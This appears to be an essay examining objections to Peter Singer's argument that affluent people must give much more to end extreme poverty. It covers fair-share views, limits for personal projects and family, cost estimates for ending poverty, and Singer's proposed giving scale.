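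Singer's complaint that a flat rate is unfair is less convincing, given his own evidence. He compares the secretary with a surgeon who takes home $300,000, and thinks the surgeon should give a much larger share of her income. But he also cites research suggesting that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which means that losing a tenth of their income would reduce both people's well-being equally. The better argument for asking more of the surgeon is that she can do far more good without hardship. A rule about income also misses people who live on large fortunes, as Aloyo points out.

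### What is left of the objection

The table applies the 0.1-point figure to the donor on $60,000 a year, assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. The calculation for the moderate version also assumes that she adds up her gifts and that a fifth of her income is the smallest morally significant loss. The last column assumes a cost of $5,500 per life saved.

| What she must give | Gift per year | Left to live on | Loss on a ten-point scale | Deaths prevented per year |
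|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,000 | $57,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $54,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Moderate version | $12,000 | $48,000 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Strong version | $58,000 | $2,000 | 3.2 | 10.5 |

The 3.2 figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from small differences in income to someone who has lost nearly everything. The donor's loss would still clearly be enormous, and the objection is strongest here. Under the strong version of the principle, the theatre would close, Tubman would be at fault, and the donor would have hardly any life of her own. Sobel's reply shows that the size of these demands can't by itself refute the principle. But people may be right to balk at them, since their reaction may reflect some other mistake in the principle, such as ignoring the difference between harming and failing to help.

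The moderate version excuses Tubman, because a grave danger to her life is morally significant. It probably excuses the theatre owner too, because closing the theatre would be a significant loss to her. But this holds only if a donor may judge her sacrifices together rather than one at a time. Otherwise, the moderate version requires nearly as much as the strong one.

The objection has very little force against a duty to give only 5 or 10 per cent. If the theatre owner earned $60,000, she could give a tenth and still put $14,000 into her theatre. Giving more would be good but not required. People can clearly give a tenth, since Jewish tradition has long asked for it and Aloyo reports that more than 8,000 people had signed Giving What We Can's pledge. Most people still don't believe that giving less is wrong. But to defend that belief by appealing to a limit on what morality can require, they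 would have to say that morality can't require a comfortable person to give up a tenth of a point of happiness to save about one life a year.

Singer can't settle for asking people to give a tenth of their income, because his basic argument requires more. A critic who thinks the strong version requires too much therefore has to say where the duty ends and why, and her feeling that the argument goes too far isn't enough to establish either.

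## The view that each person owes only a fair share

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Kwame Anthony Appiah think a person's duty to give ends at the amount that would be enough if everybody gave. They agree with Singer that affluent people must provide enough to end large-scale extreme poverty, but they think affluent people owe this as a group, so nobody has to do more than her part. In The Life You Can Save, Singer quotes Appiah's complaint that most people aren't doing their share and that he can't be required "to derail my life to take up the slack".

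Murphy developed this view in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He thinks people are mistaken about what bothers them about very demanding principles, since any morality can be very demanding in bad circumstances. In one of his examples, retold in *Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni 2012), an American parent has a chronically ill child and no health insurance. She may be obliged to take the best-paid job she can find and spend her wages on medical bills, and people who aren't utilitarians can accept that. Murphy thinks the real problem with utilitarian giving is that people who do their part must also do the parts of those who don't.

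Liam Murphy proposes a "compliance condition", under which a principle of beneficence may not require more of a person because others do less. To apply it, a person works out how well off she would be if everyone did what the principle requires from now on. She then does as much good as she can without ending up worse off than that.

### Working out the share

Singer assumes for the sake of argument that Murphy and Appiah are right, and works out what each person would owe. He starts with three researchers' estimate of the poverty gap, the total by which poor people's incomes fall short of the poverty line. With the line at $1.90 a day, the gap was about $80 billion a year, down from $300 billion in 1980. The countries of the OECD, most of them rich, had a combined income of $49.78 trillion in 2017, so 0.16 per cent of their income would have closed the gap. Americans spent $72.5 billion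 on alcohol that year, and half of that would have covered their share.

Singer calls this a thought experiment. The money would have to arrive every year. The sum leaves out the cost of delivering it, the money that would go to corrupt officials or people above the poverty line, the price rises that might follow when millions of people have more to spend, and population growth.

For a more realistic figure, Singer turns to The Economist, which in 2015 estimated that lifting everyone above the poverty line would cost about $65 billion a year. He doubts this estimate because it is less than the poverty gap itself, so he doubles it to $130 billion, assuming that the editors of a respected financial magazine wouldn't be wrong by more than half. He estimates that at least a billion people earn more than the average income in Portugal. If they split the cost equally, each would owe $130 a year.

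That method is weak, and newer research suggests a higher figure. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from 23 countries where half the world's poor live. Stanford's business school explains that the poverty gap equals the cost of ending poverty only if someone knows every household's exact income. Real programmes have to estimate incomes, so some money goes to people who don't need it. Allowing for this, Sahoo and colleagues find that reducing extreme poverty in those countries from 12 per cent of people to 1 per cent would cost $170 billion a year, 5.5 times the corresponding fall in the poverty gap. Extending the estimate to the whole world gives a cost of about 0.3 per cent of global output, or $318 billion a year according to *The low, low cost of ending extreme poverty* (2025).

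*The low, low cost of ending extreme poverty* points out that these estimates use the old line of $2.15 a day. The new line of $3 is 40 per cent higher, and about 18 per cent more people fall below it. If the cost rises in proportion to both, $318 billion becomes about $525 billion. Adjusting Singer's $80 billion in the same way, for a $3 line and 811 million people, gives about $140 billion. Both adjustments are rough because they assume that poor people fall short of the new line by the same proportion as they did of the old one.

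| Estimate | Poverty line | Cost per year | Share for each of a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty gap, as in Singer's book | $1.90 | $80 billion | $80 |
| Singer's doubling of The Economist's figure | $1.90 | $130 billion | $130 |
| Poverty gap, updated | $3 | about $140 billion | about $140 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | $2.15 | $318 billion | $318 |
| Sahoo and colleagues, updated | $3 | about $525 billion | about $525 |

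A fair share of $525 is under 1 per cent of income for a donor earning $60,000. It would be a larger percentage for someone earning just above the Portuguese average, which is why Singer prefers a sliding scale.

Even the last row is incomplete. Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*, want a trial across a whole country, because nobody knows how well cash programmes would work on that scale. Prices barely rose in the Kenyan cash trial, but a steady inflow of foreign money could affect a country's exchange rate, and disputes over who qualifies could become political. Both Faye, who runs GiveDirectly, and Paul Niehaus, who co-founded it and worked on the cost estimate, have reasons to be hopeful about cash.

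The group may also owe more than it would take to get everyone to $3 a day. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, found that a line of $3.65 matched people's access to basic health care, education and nutrition better than the old line of $2.15 did. Murphy's principle doesn't stop at a poverty line. *Give Till It Hurts?* (Noggle, 2009) describes the most anyone owes under it as the sacrifice that would be best if everyone else also made the best sacrifice. A dollar would still do more good in Malawi than in Chicago after everyone in Malawi had passed $3 a day, so affluent people would have to go on giving. Murphy's fair share could therefore be much larger than $525, but working out how much larger would require knowing how so much giving would affect the world's economy.

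### Ten children and ten adults

Singer had already considered a version of this view in 1972: he need give no more than £5 to Bengal, because there would be enough if everyone in his position gave that amount. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, quotes his reply that "by giving more than £5 I will prevent more suffering". In his 1999 article, Singer said that letting children die because others had not done their part would be "taking fairness too far".

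Singer challenges the fair-share view with a variation on the pond case. Ten children have fallen in, and ten adults have just arrived, all equally able to help. You pull out one child and look up, expecting the others to have done the same. Four of them have, but five have walked on, and five children are still in the water. On the fair-share view, you owe nothing more, since all the children would be safe if every adult had saved one. Singer asks whether you and the other four may leave the remaining five to drown.

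Singer thinks that the adults who walked away have made themselves irrelevant and "might as well be so many rocks". If they had been rocks, there would have been five adults for ten children, and your share would have been two. So the fair-share view has the very odd result that a child is worse off because five people who could have saved her came by and didn't.

Murphy accepts that you do nothing wrong by leaving a second child to drown, but says this would show that you had an "appalling character". We might shun someone so indifferent to a child drowning in front of him. Singer replies that the person also acted wrongly, because he let a child die when he could easily have saved her.

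If the man who leaves the second child to drown has done nothing wrong, Murphy needs to explain what is appalling about him. People can act permissibly from horrible motives, as when someone tells the truth only to hurt a friend, but a kind person would have told the friend the same truth. At the pond, people object to his leaving the child, and they would still object if he wept as he did it.

Murphy's condition limits how much the rescuer must sacrifice, not how many children he must save, so it doesn't always let him stop after one child. If his shoes are already ruined and a second rescue would leave him no worse off, he has to go back. DiGiovanni therefore changes the example so that saving the second child would also ruin an expensive watch. That would leave the rescuer worse off than if the other adult had helped, so the condition lets him stop. It is hard to believe that the watch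 could determine whether he has to save the second child.

Singer compares people who insist on fair shares to a driver who refuses to let a queue-jumper cut in. The queue-jumper is behaving unfairly, but a sensible driver would let him in rather than risk a crash. Singer says that people who refuse to do more than their share "as a matter of principle" are making a fetish of fairness.

### Who is being unfair to whom

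Someone who rescues a second child because others walked on does seem to have a complaint. *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* treats it as showing a fault in the principle that requires the second rescue, but other philosophers have argued that her complaint is against the people who walked on.

Finley thinks people who don't help wrong both the children they fail to save and the rescuers who have to do more because of them. A rescuer can resent the extra burden, but it doesn't justify letting a child drown, because the child didn't cause it. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, adds that if nobody should suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should the people in need, who suffer far more than the rescuers do.

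Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, makes a similar argument about countries that take in refugees. A country that does more than its share because others refuse has a claim to compensation from them, but it still owes help to the refugees, even though the other countries have treated it unjustly. She compares the country's claim to a right that you aren't allowed to enforce. If the only way to stop a thief from taking your car were to shoot a bystander in the leg, you would have to let the car go, though the thief would still be wronging you.

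In practice, donors have nobody to collect from, so their claim to compensation does little for them. But that is no reason to make poor people bear the loss instead.

According to Finley, Michael Ridge thinks that rescuers and the people who need rescuing should share the extra burden that non-givers leave. Finley objects that the people in need never had a duty to bear any of the burden, so it is unclear why they should acquire one when someone else fails. His objection seems right where lives are at stake, since neither a drowning child nor a child with malaria can take on half the extra burden.

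People who don't give may say that their refusal added nothing to anyone else's burden. Finley tests this with six drowning children and three adults, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones points out that if he alone had joined her, they would have saved three each, so her work would have been the same. Smith can say this too. But if both had helped, she would have had to save only two. Finley concludes that both are to blame, because their refusals together caused her extra work and each could have done his part. Someone who never gives to the poor is in the same position as Jones. If that person alone started giving, no other donor's duty would shrink noticeably, but it would if millions of such people did.

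L. Jonathan Cohen, who defended fair shares in 1981, worried that a duty to take up the slack would encourage people to shirk, since they could count on more conscientious people to make up the difference. Finley answers that shirkers remain responsible for their own share even when someone else does it. The worry also has little force for world poverty, because conscientious people plainly aren't making up the difference.

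### When a duty can stop at one's share

Stemplowska has two objections to a duty that never changes with what others do. Suppose one person easily saves all ten children. If the other nine adults' duties were fixed in advance, each would still have to save a child, which is absurd. This objection doesn't seem to apply to Murphy's view, because his condition only sets a maximum, and a duty below the maximum can shrink or vanish. Her other objection is better. Most people think that strangers may have to help children whose parents were murdered, though nobody would need to help them if the murderer had done his duty. So other people's wrongdoing can increase what we owe.

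She doesn't think people must always make up for others who fail to do their share, however. If some teachers don't mark their exam papers, or some parents don't help to tidy up after a school event, she doubts that the rest have to do it for them. The duty to do more applies when people are in dire need. This explains why the fair-share view can seem like common sense when people are cleaning a shared kitchen but monstrous when children are drowning in a pond, and extreme poverty is much more like the second case.

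The political theorist David Miller (not Richard Miller, who accepts a limited duty to help) thinks that nobody may force people or countries to do more than their share, but that they still have a humanitarian obligation to do more. Singer can accept this, since he asks people to give and does not propose to force them.

### How much weight fairness has

Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, keeps fairness in the argument but rejects Murphy's fixed limit. Murphy had hesitated to call it unfair to require extra of people, because the utilitarian principle requires the same of everyone. Horton replies with the example of Jake, a prisoner who works extra for a month in return for extra rations. The warden then demands another month's work. He can't defend himself by saying that he cheats all the prisoners equally. In the same way, a principle is unfair if it divides a common task among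 the people who help instead of everyone who should.

But unfairness can be slight or serious. Horton thinks that when a second rescue requires little extra sacrifice, the objection is too weak to outweigh a life. When the extra sacrifice is large, the objection might be decisive, even if the benefit to others is still great. He doesn't say how large the sacrifice must be.

The size of the extra cost depends on how many others give. At $525 billion a year, shared equally among the people who pay:

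| Who pays, out of a billion affluent people | Each payer's part | Part of a $60,000 income |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $525 | 0.9% |
| One in ten | $5,250 | 9% |
| One in a hundred | $52,500 | 88% |

The last row shows the case Appiah fears, since trying to live on the remaining $7,500 would certainly derail a person's life. But his remark doesn't excuse someone who stops at $525. She could give ten times as much and still have about $55,000 a year, and each extra $5,500 would save a child's life. People who appeal to fairness often jump from the claim that they needn't ruin themselves to the claim that they needn't do more than their share.

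Singer admits that the ten-children case doesn't prove that fairness makes no difference, because it involves only a small extra sacrifice. Perhaps, he says, a person who is making up for others must go beyond her fair share but may stop before she sacrifices something nearly as important as the life she would save. He finds it difficult to say how much weight fairness should have, if any. He insists only that even if nobody has to derail her life, most people may still have to do much more than they do now.

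This is a bigger concession than he suggests. The sacrifice principle makes no exception for people whose neighbours give nothing, and almost everyone who gives is in that position. If fairness lets them stop giving earlier, the principle as he states it is false. He could try to save it by counting the unfairness as part of the donor's sacrifice. But then he would have to explain how being treated unfairly by strangers could matter nearly as much as a child's life, and his own example of the driver in the queue suggests that it doesn't.

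## Limits for personal projects and family

Besides fairness, one reason for a donor to stop giving sooner than Singer tells her to is that she has her own life to lead. According to Davis (2024), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, a popular view among philosophers is that people must give to strangers, but only as much as leaves room for their own values. Those who hold this view disagree about where the duty stops.

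Suppose a couple in Chicago live on a combined $60,000 a year. They want to buy a $1,100 stereo, take a $5,500 holiday abroad, and put $5,500 a year into a pension. They expect to work for 20 more years and then be retired for 20, so each year's pension payment would raise their income in one year of retirement from $30,000 to $35,500, ignoring interest. At $5,500 per life saved, donating the stereo money would save a fifth of a life on average, the holiday money one life, and the pension money one life a year.

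Under the strong version of Singer's principle, the couple would have to give up the stereo and the holiday. They would almost certainly have to give up the pension too, since being somewhat poorer in old age is hardly comparable to 20 deaths. They would then have to keep cutting back until they could barely support themselves.

### Counting your own interests for more

One way to set the limit is Samuel Scheffler's proposal that people may give their own interests a fixed multiple of the weight they give other people's. Scheffler (1994) calls this permission an "agent-centred prerogative". Kagan criticised the use of a fixed multiple. If the multiple were ten, a person could keep something for herself unless giving it up would do others more than ten times as much good as she would lose. She may always choose to do the most good, but when the sacrifice is too large relative to the good it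 does, it is supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

Scheffler's reason develops Williams's complaint about integrity. People don't come to care about their friends and projects by working out how much these contribute to the world, yet consequentialism lets people spend time and energy on them only in strict proportion to that contribution. Scheffler also rejects the simpler remedy of releasing people from morality for half of their time, because it would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist and let the egoist do anything at all.

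He doesn't say how large the multiple should be, though it determines how much people may keep instead of giving to the poor. On GiveWell's valuation of a child's life and the logarithmic curve used earlier, the stereo money would do others about 430 times as much good as the couple would lose by giving it up. The figure is about 420 for the holiday and about 240 for the pension, which is lower because they would be poorer when they received the money. With a multiple of 300, they could have the pension but not the stereo or the holiday.

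Multiples this large have troubling implications in other cases. Noggle imagines someone whose dream of learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight. Lessons cost $5,000, which would treat 2,500 people for trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness. If each of them would otherwise go blind, he can justify the lessons only by counting his own interests 10,000 times as heavily as a stranger's. He could then refuse to spend a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a fire about to destroy a stranger's uninsured $10,000 car. Few people with untreated trachoma go blind, so 10,000 is too high, but even a multiple of 430 would let him refuse the dollar when a stranger no richer than he is stood to lose $400.

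*A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* replaces Scheffler's fixed proportion with a non-proportional relationship. A multiple that shrank for tiny sacrifices would handle the case of the bottle of water. But the couple could then have to give up their stereo $10 at a time, since each $10 is also a tiny sacrifice.

### Goals worth keeping

Richard Miller, whom Singer counts as the least demanding of his moderate critics, judges a person's general attitude to people in need instead of each gift. *Miller's Tale* (Slater 2021) quotes Miller's Principle of Sympathy, which requires a person's concern for needy people to be strong enough that any stronger concern would carry a significant risk of making her life worse, assuming she has met her other responsibilities. It doesn't require more than that. Missing a small treat doesn't make her life worse in Miller's sense, but giving up a worthwhile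 goal that she identifies with does.

Miller bases the limits on what people must give on equal respect. He thinks an act is wrong only if nobody who respected everyone equally could choose it. Equal respect doesn't require equal concern, so a mother may be far more distressed by her own daughter's illness than by a stranger's. It also includes self-respect, so one needn't "do violence to who one is".

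According to The Life You Can Save, Miller allows occasional stylish clothes, meals in good restaurants, and a "more than minimal" stereo for someone who loves the finer points of musical performance. The couple could therefore buy the stereo if music means that much to them. They could also go abroad now and then, and save for their pension, since a pinched old age would make their lives worse as a whole.

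Miller's principle requires too little of people with expensive goals. Miller accepts that Louis, a character he takes from Ronald Dworkin, may owe little or nothing because his life revolves around extremely refined food and drink. Slater adds the example of Leona Helmsley, a billionaire famous for her meanness. If she had delighted in being a villain and built her identity on it, the principle couldn't have required her to become more sympathetic. Miller could rule out vicious goals, but then he would need a contentious theory of what makes a life go well, and he wants to stay close to ordinary moral thinking.

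It is also unclear what baseline Miller's principle uses to judge whether giving makes someone's life worse. Slater gives the example of Noah, who loves whisky and gives away a tenth of a modest income. If he stopped giving, he could buy another good bottle every month. His life is therefore already worse than it would be if he gave nothing, so by that comparison the principle might permit him to give less. If the baseline is instead his life at his present level of giving, generous people start from a lower point than mean ones. Miller expects his principle to make most affluent people give much more, but if the baseline is a life without giving, it might permit them to give less.

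Cullity, by contrast, thinks people must give until giving more would mean sacrificing goods that enrich a life in themselves, such as friendship, music and a part in their community. If a cheaper way of enjoying such a good is not much worse, they have to choose it, except where their deepest commitments are involved. So the couple would have to buy a $300 stereo if it sounded nearly as good, and take a $1,500 week by a lake instead of going abroad if it did as much for them. They could save for a pension that let them keep seeing their friends and hearing music in old age.

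Singer's strong version implies that it is wrong to pursue friendships and projects except as far as they help you to give more. Cullity argues that this is inconsistent with the duty to help. Noggle illustrates the argument with two sisters, long separated and desperate to meet. If you could reunite them by emailing one of them an address, you ought to, because their relationship is good for them. But nobody has a duty to help a person get something it would be wrong for him to have. For example, you shouldn't mend a gangster's jammed gun. So if the strong version were true, the sisters' wish to be together, or a drowning man's wish to get back to his friends, couldn't oblige you to help. Since such wishes plainly can, the strong version must be false. Cullity concludes that duties to help make sense only if it isn't wrong to pursue the personal interests around which people build their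 lives.

Cullity's argument is ingenious, but Brand-Ballard finds a gap in it. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, and you own a few of them but stole the rest. Even if I should leave the bag there because other reasons outweigh your claim to your own diamonds, that claim is still a reason to fetch it. In the same way, the drowning man's friendships can be a reason to save him even if he ought to have spent less on them and given more. Here nothing outweighs the reason, because letting him drown wouldn't make anybody more generous. The objection seems right. If it is, Cullity has shown that goods like friendship matter, which Singer never denied, but not that people may keep them.

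### The best code for everyone

Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone in each new generation grew up with it. Driver (2002) quotes this definition in a review with the same title as Hooker's book, *Ideal Code, Real World*. The results are people's well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and they include the burden of getting people to accept the code. Teaching everyone to care for strangers as much as for friends would be an enormous burden, so the best code would not require it.

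Hooker's rule requires people to help those in greater need until their sacrifices add up to a significant cost over their lives. He says this threshold isn't so high that anyone would have to give up personal projects or deep relationships. According to Singer, Hooker thinks someone who regularly gives a little money or time would meet it. A couple could therefore have a stereo, a holiday and a pension, as long as they also gave regularly and their gifts added up to a significant cost.

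Driver wonders whether Hooker's rule demands enough. Suppose Molly could prevent hundreds of children from going blind by giving her whole fortune to Oxfam. Under Hooker's rule, it seems she may keep it, and Driver doubts that this fits the common belief that people must sometimes give up personal projects for a greater good.

Another problem is that Hooker's code is designed for a world in which nearly all affluent people accept it. In that world, a fair share of about $525 a year might be enough to end extreme poverty, so it is hard to see why the code would require a significant cost unless it also aimed to relieve much milder poverty. In the actual world, few people give much and far more need goes unmet, so a rule designed for widespread giving may be the wrong one to follow. Hooker's threshold probably comes more from his aim of matching people's considered convictions than from any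 calculation of results.

### The couple's decisions

The table compares the verdicts. The entry for Miller is based on the couple going abroad every second year and to the lake in the other years.

| Standard | Stereo, $1,100 | Holiday, $5,500 | Pension, $5,500 a year | Money freed for giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong version | No | No | No | $12,100 this year, then much more |
| Scheffler | If the multiple is at least 430 | If it is at least 420 | If it is at least 240 | From nothing to $12,100 |
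| Miller | Yes, if music is one of their goals | Every second year | Yes | $2,000 a year on average |
| Cullity | A $300 one | The lake, for $1,500 | Enough for a full old age | $4,800 this year |
| Hooker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No set sum, but regular gifts |

Cullity's couple would save nearly one child this year, and the strong version's couple would save two from these decisions alone.

Any standard that counts past sacrifices toward a limit seems to let a donor who has reached that limit walk past a drowning child. Cullity answers that she can rescue the child and deduct the price of the ruined trousers from next month's donation. Noggle replies that some people have nothing left to deduct it from, such as a firefighter who suffered lasting injuries while rescuing children from a burning bus. Hooker admits that letting such a person walk on seems "counterintuitively mean" but sees no other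 way to keep morality from being outrageously demanding.

There may be two duties to help. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, separates a duty to contribute regularly to lasting need from a duty to make large sacrifices in a crisis that involves you personally. Someone who has given all she must to charity still has to wade in to save a drowning child. Noggle drops the limit and says that everyone must make other people's welfare one of the fundamental concerns of her life. He compares this to Jane's project of restoring her old house. She can skip a weekend, but if she never works on it, nobody will believe that she cares about it. A person who cared about others in this way wouldn't leave a child to drown, whatever she had already given. His proposal doesn't settle whether $5,500 is too much for the couple to spend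 on a holiday, though years of holidays and no gifts would show that they were failing to make others' welfare a fundamental concern.

### Poverty as an emergency

Singer accepts that the things Miller, Cullity and Hooker want to protect are valuable. "I'm all for pleasure," he writes, other things being equal. But he calls the present an emergency because about 15,000 children were dying each day, according to the 2018 report he cites, and the toll is only a little lower now. In his view, anyone who buys good stereo equipment values her own enjoyment more than whether other people live or die.

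Singer adds that his agreement with these three philosophers matters more than their differences, since they all condemn giving nothing or very little. This agreement holds for the couple but is less certain for people like Louis, whom Miller's principle may excuse almost entirely. On Scheffler's view, which Singer doesn't discuss here, the couple wouldn't have to give anything if the multiple were above about 440.

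Singer's argument gets some of its force from calling extreme poverty an emergency. When a ship is sinking, nobody objects to missing dinner, partly because the crisis will soon be over. Extreme poverty will probably outlast today's donors, so if they put their plans aside until it ends, they will never carry them out. Calling poverty an emergency therefore assumes that people must give up their projects for good, which defenders of a more moderate duty to give dispute.

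But emergencies can last for years. Britain rationed food for 14 years during and after the Second World War, and people who would have liked more butter accepted that others needed it too. Still, the government made nearly everyone share that sacrifice, and people expected it to end. The couple would be giving things up while their neighbours still took holidays in Spain.

Woollard's distinction has a similar weakness. She says she chose her criteria for personal involvement, such as being nearby, because people will rarely meet them, so that the duty stays limited. This gives a reader who doubts that the duty is limited no reason to treat a child with malaria differently from one drowning in a pond.

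Singer could drop the word and keep the comparison, since a child's death is as bad in a lasting crisis as in a brief one. But then his reply restates the sacrifice principle. Miller, Cullity and Hooker agree that a life matters more than a stereo, but they deny that people must always choose what matters more, and the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Your child and other people's children

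Most parents would give up a stereo long before they asked their children to go without. Miller's principle allows for this because it applies only after a person has met her other responsibilities. Scheffler's principle would let a mother attend to her children far more than an impartial calculation allows. It would also let her neglect them for the greater good, but perhaps not for her own sake, since by choosing to have them she may have lost the right to put her interests above theirs.

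The sacrifice principle lets a parent save her own child instead of one stranger's, but it is hard to see how it could let her choose her child over a thousand others. Singer opens his chapter on families with an 1895 story by Charlotte Perkins Gilman. A woman sees a dam giving way and runs past the house where her baby is sleeping to warn the village below. She saves 1,500 people and drowns when she goes back for the child, who survives. A neighbour with thirteen children calls her an unnatural mother.

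Zell Kravinsky came close to living by that mother's standard. He made about $45 million in property, set up trust funds for his wife and children and his sister's children, and gave away almost all the rest, keeping a modest house and about $80,000. He then gave a kidney to a stranger. He put the risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000 and said that anyone who refuses to donate values their own life 4,000 times as highly as a stranger's, a ratio he called "obscene". A study Singer cites found a risk of 1 in 3,225 overall, and less than 1 in 7,500 for donors without high blood pressure.

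Kravinsky's wife objected that one of their children might need the kidney someday. He told The New Yorker that he wouldn't let many children die so that his own could live, and that he didn't know whether two children should die to save one of his. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson told the magazine that a father who is no more concerned about his own children's lives than about anyone else's is "just flatly a defective parent".

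Singer argues that people don't always expect parents to put their children first. Abraham, for example, is honoured for his readiness to sacrifice Isaac. In Joseph Kanon's novel *The Good German*, a Jewish woman in wartime Berlin identifies hidden Jews for the Nazis, partly to keep her own son alive. If we condemn her, we accept that there are limits to what a parent may do for a child, and Singer asks whether letting other people's children die might also breach those limits.

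That example gives Singer less support than he needs, because the woman helps to kill people, which nearly everyone thinks is worse than failing to save them. Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son horrifies many modern readers. Thomson's charge is also about how a father should feel, and Singer admits that children might well be disturbed to learn that their father would let them die to save strangers. But a father can love his children more than anyone else's and still refuse to buy them expensive trainers, so her charge doesn't justify spending on luxuries.

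After failing to save a baby in Haiti, Paul Farmer, the doctor who co-founded the charity Partners in Health, began to weep and realised that he was picturing his own daughter in its place. He thought that loving her more than his patients was "a failure of empathy". He carried a photograph of her alongside one of a malnourished Haitian child of about the same age, and he spent much of his time away from home because he believed that someone would die if he worked less. He didn't ask the same of others. He encouraged his colleagues to take holidays, though he never did, and he didn't criticise people's luxuries as long as they gave something to the poor.

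Singer thinks the conflict between being an ideal parent and valuing all lives equally is real and can't be resolved. He mentions that Israeli kibbutzim tried to raise children communally but gave up after parents kept sneaking into the children's house to cuddle their children. Because children do best when their parents love them specially, he concludes that parents may meet their own children's basic needs before strangers' needs, but may not buy them luxuries while strangers lack necessities. This reason for favouring one's own children is impartial, but many parents would say that they feed their daughter first because she is theirs, whatever the effects of family life on children in general.

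Singer thinks a local state school that is adequate but not outstanding is good enough, and that parents can give what they save on private school fees to strangers. When his Princeton students ask whether their parents are wrong to pay the full cost, $73,450 in 2019–20, he says it is justified only as an investment that will benefit others as well. Donating the cost of four years would save about 53 lives, so a graduate who gave $6,000 a year would need nearly 49 years to make up for it, unless her degree helped the poor in other ways.

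It can also be hard to tell a need from a luxury. Kravinsky's children had a home and trust funds, so by any ordinary measure their basic needs were met. But his wife was unhappy and he feared becoming estranged from his children, so he went back to investing in real estate, made more money and bought the family a bigger house. The house was a luxury, but his children needed their father, and he seems to have thought he couldn't stay close to them without it.

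## The giving scale proposed for the public

In the tenth chapter of *The Life You Can Save*, Singer asks financially comfortable people to give roughly 5 per cent of their income, people who earn less to give less, and the very rich to give much more. He concedes that this falls far short of what his basic argument requires.

Singer thinks that if he urged every comfortable person to give until she was close to poverty, few would do it, and some might decide that living ethically is hopeless and stop trying. He therefore thinks he should advocate whatever level of giving will raise the most money for the poor. The right public standard depends on how people respond to a request, which has no bearing on his basic argument about what a gift achieves and what the giver loses.

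In Slate Star Codex's *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018), Scott Alexander compares a moral standard to a price. Society sells people the right to think of themselves as good, and they pay in effort. If the price is too low, society misses out on effort people would gladly have made, and if it is too high, nobody buys. Alexander used to think he was a bad person for giving so little to charity and would still be one if he gave more, so he didn't increase his giving. Then he met a group of people who had all agreed to give 10 per cent and thought that anyone who did so should feel proud, and he immediately pledged to do the same.

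By this reasoning, a 5 per cent standard is better than a 10 per cent standard only if more than twice as many people with similar incomes would follow it. Singer has no evidence that they would. He cites research in which callers to American public radio stations gave more after hearing about other people's large gifts, but this research doesn't show which figure would work best. Singer called the levels in his first scale "somewhat arbitrary" when he presented it at the Carnegie Council in March 2009.

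### The brackets

The 2019 scale covers the upper half of American taxpayers and uses tax data for 2016. Incomes are before tax but after certain deductions, such as retirement savings. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, as in an income tax, except that the 1 per cent rate applies to all of the first $81,000.

| Income | Share of all taxpayers | Rate | Raised per year |
|---|---|---|---|
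| $40,000–$81,000 | 25% | 1% | $20 billion |
| $81,001–$140,000 | 15% | 5% | $43 billion |
| $140,001–$320,000 | 8% | 10% | $110 billion |
| $320,001–$480,000 | 1% | 15% | $34 billion |
| $480,001–$2 million | 0.9% | 20% | $144 billion |
| $2 million–$11 million | 0.09% | 25% | $107 billion |
| $11 million–$53 million | 0.009% | 33.3% | $72 billion |
| Over $53 million | 0.001% | 50% | $88 billion |

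A donor earning $60,000 would give 1 per cent, or $600. A donor earning $120,000 would give 1 per cent of the first $81,000 ($810) and 5 per cent of the remaining $39,000 ($1,950), for a total of $2,760, or 2.3 per cent of her income. At $5,500 per life saved, the first donor would save a life about every nine years and the second about every two years.

Under the scale Singer proposes for the public, a taxpayer gives 5 per cent of her whole income only when she earns about $205,000, which puts her among the top 5 per cent of earners. Singer starts with flat rates, under which someone earning $139,000 gives 5 per cent of all of it, or $6,950. If her income rose to $140,000, she would owe 10 per cent and end up about $6,000 worse off, so he switches to brackets like those of an income tax. He calls this "fine-tuning", but it cuts her gift to $3,710 and reduces the total from everyone earning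 between $81,000 and $140,000 from about $111 billion to $43 billion.

In the first edition, Singer had asked for more from people just inside the top tenth. He explained on the radio programme The World that people earning up to $105,000 would give 1 per cent and people above that 5 per cent, rising to a third for the extremely wealthy. The Nation's *Lifestyles of the Rich and Generous?* calculated that someone on $147,000 would give $7,350. Under the 2019 scale the same person would give $4,460, although each dollar was worth less after ten years of inflation. People earning between $81,000 and $105,000 would give somewhat more than before, and the top rate rose from a third to a half.

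### What the organisation recommends now

Singer's nonprofit still has an online calculator based on the 2019 scale. The Life You Can Save's *Take the Pledge* says the recommended amounts should have a "barely noticeable impact on your standard of living". A post on an effective altruism forum, *The Life You Can Save suggests people earning 40 to 80 k$/year*, calls 1 per cent too little. A single New Yorker earning $40,000 keeps about $31,300 after tax, and 1 per cent of that is 86 cents a day, less than half the price of a basic hamburger. One reader replied that living in New York on that income would probably leave them constantly stressed. Another had lived in Lyon on 36,000 a year and given away a third.

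The organisation's co-chief executive, Jessica, answered that its job is to get as many people as possible to give to the charities it recommends, and that small, achievable goals are a good way to change behaviour. It encourages people to start with any amount, even a single gift of $10. She added that the organisation had removed its pledge from the site's navigation "for internal business reasons", and people could now reach the calculator only by a direct link. Most visitors presumably no longer see a recommended percentage.

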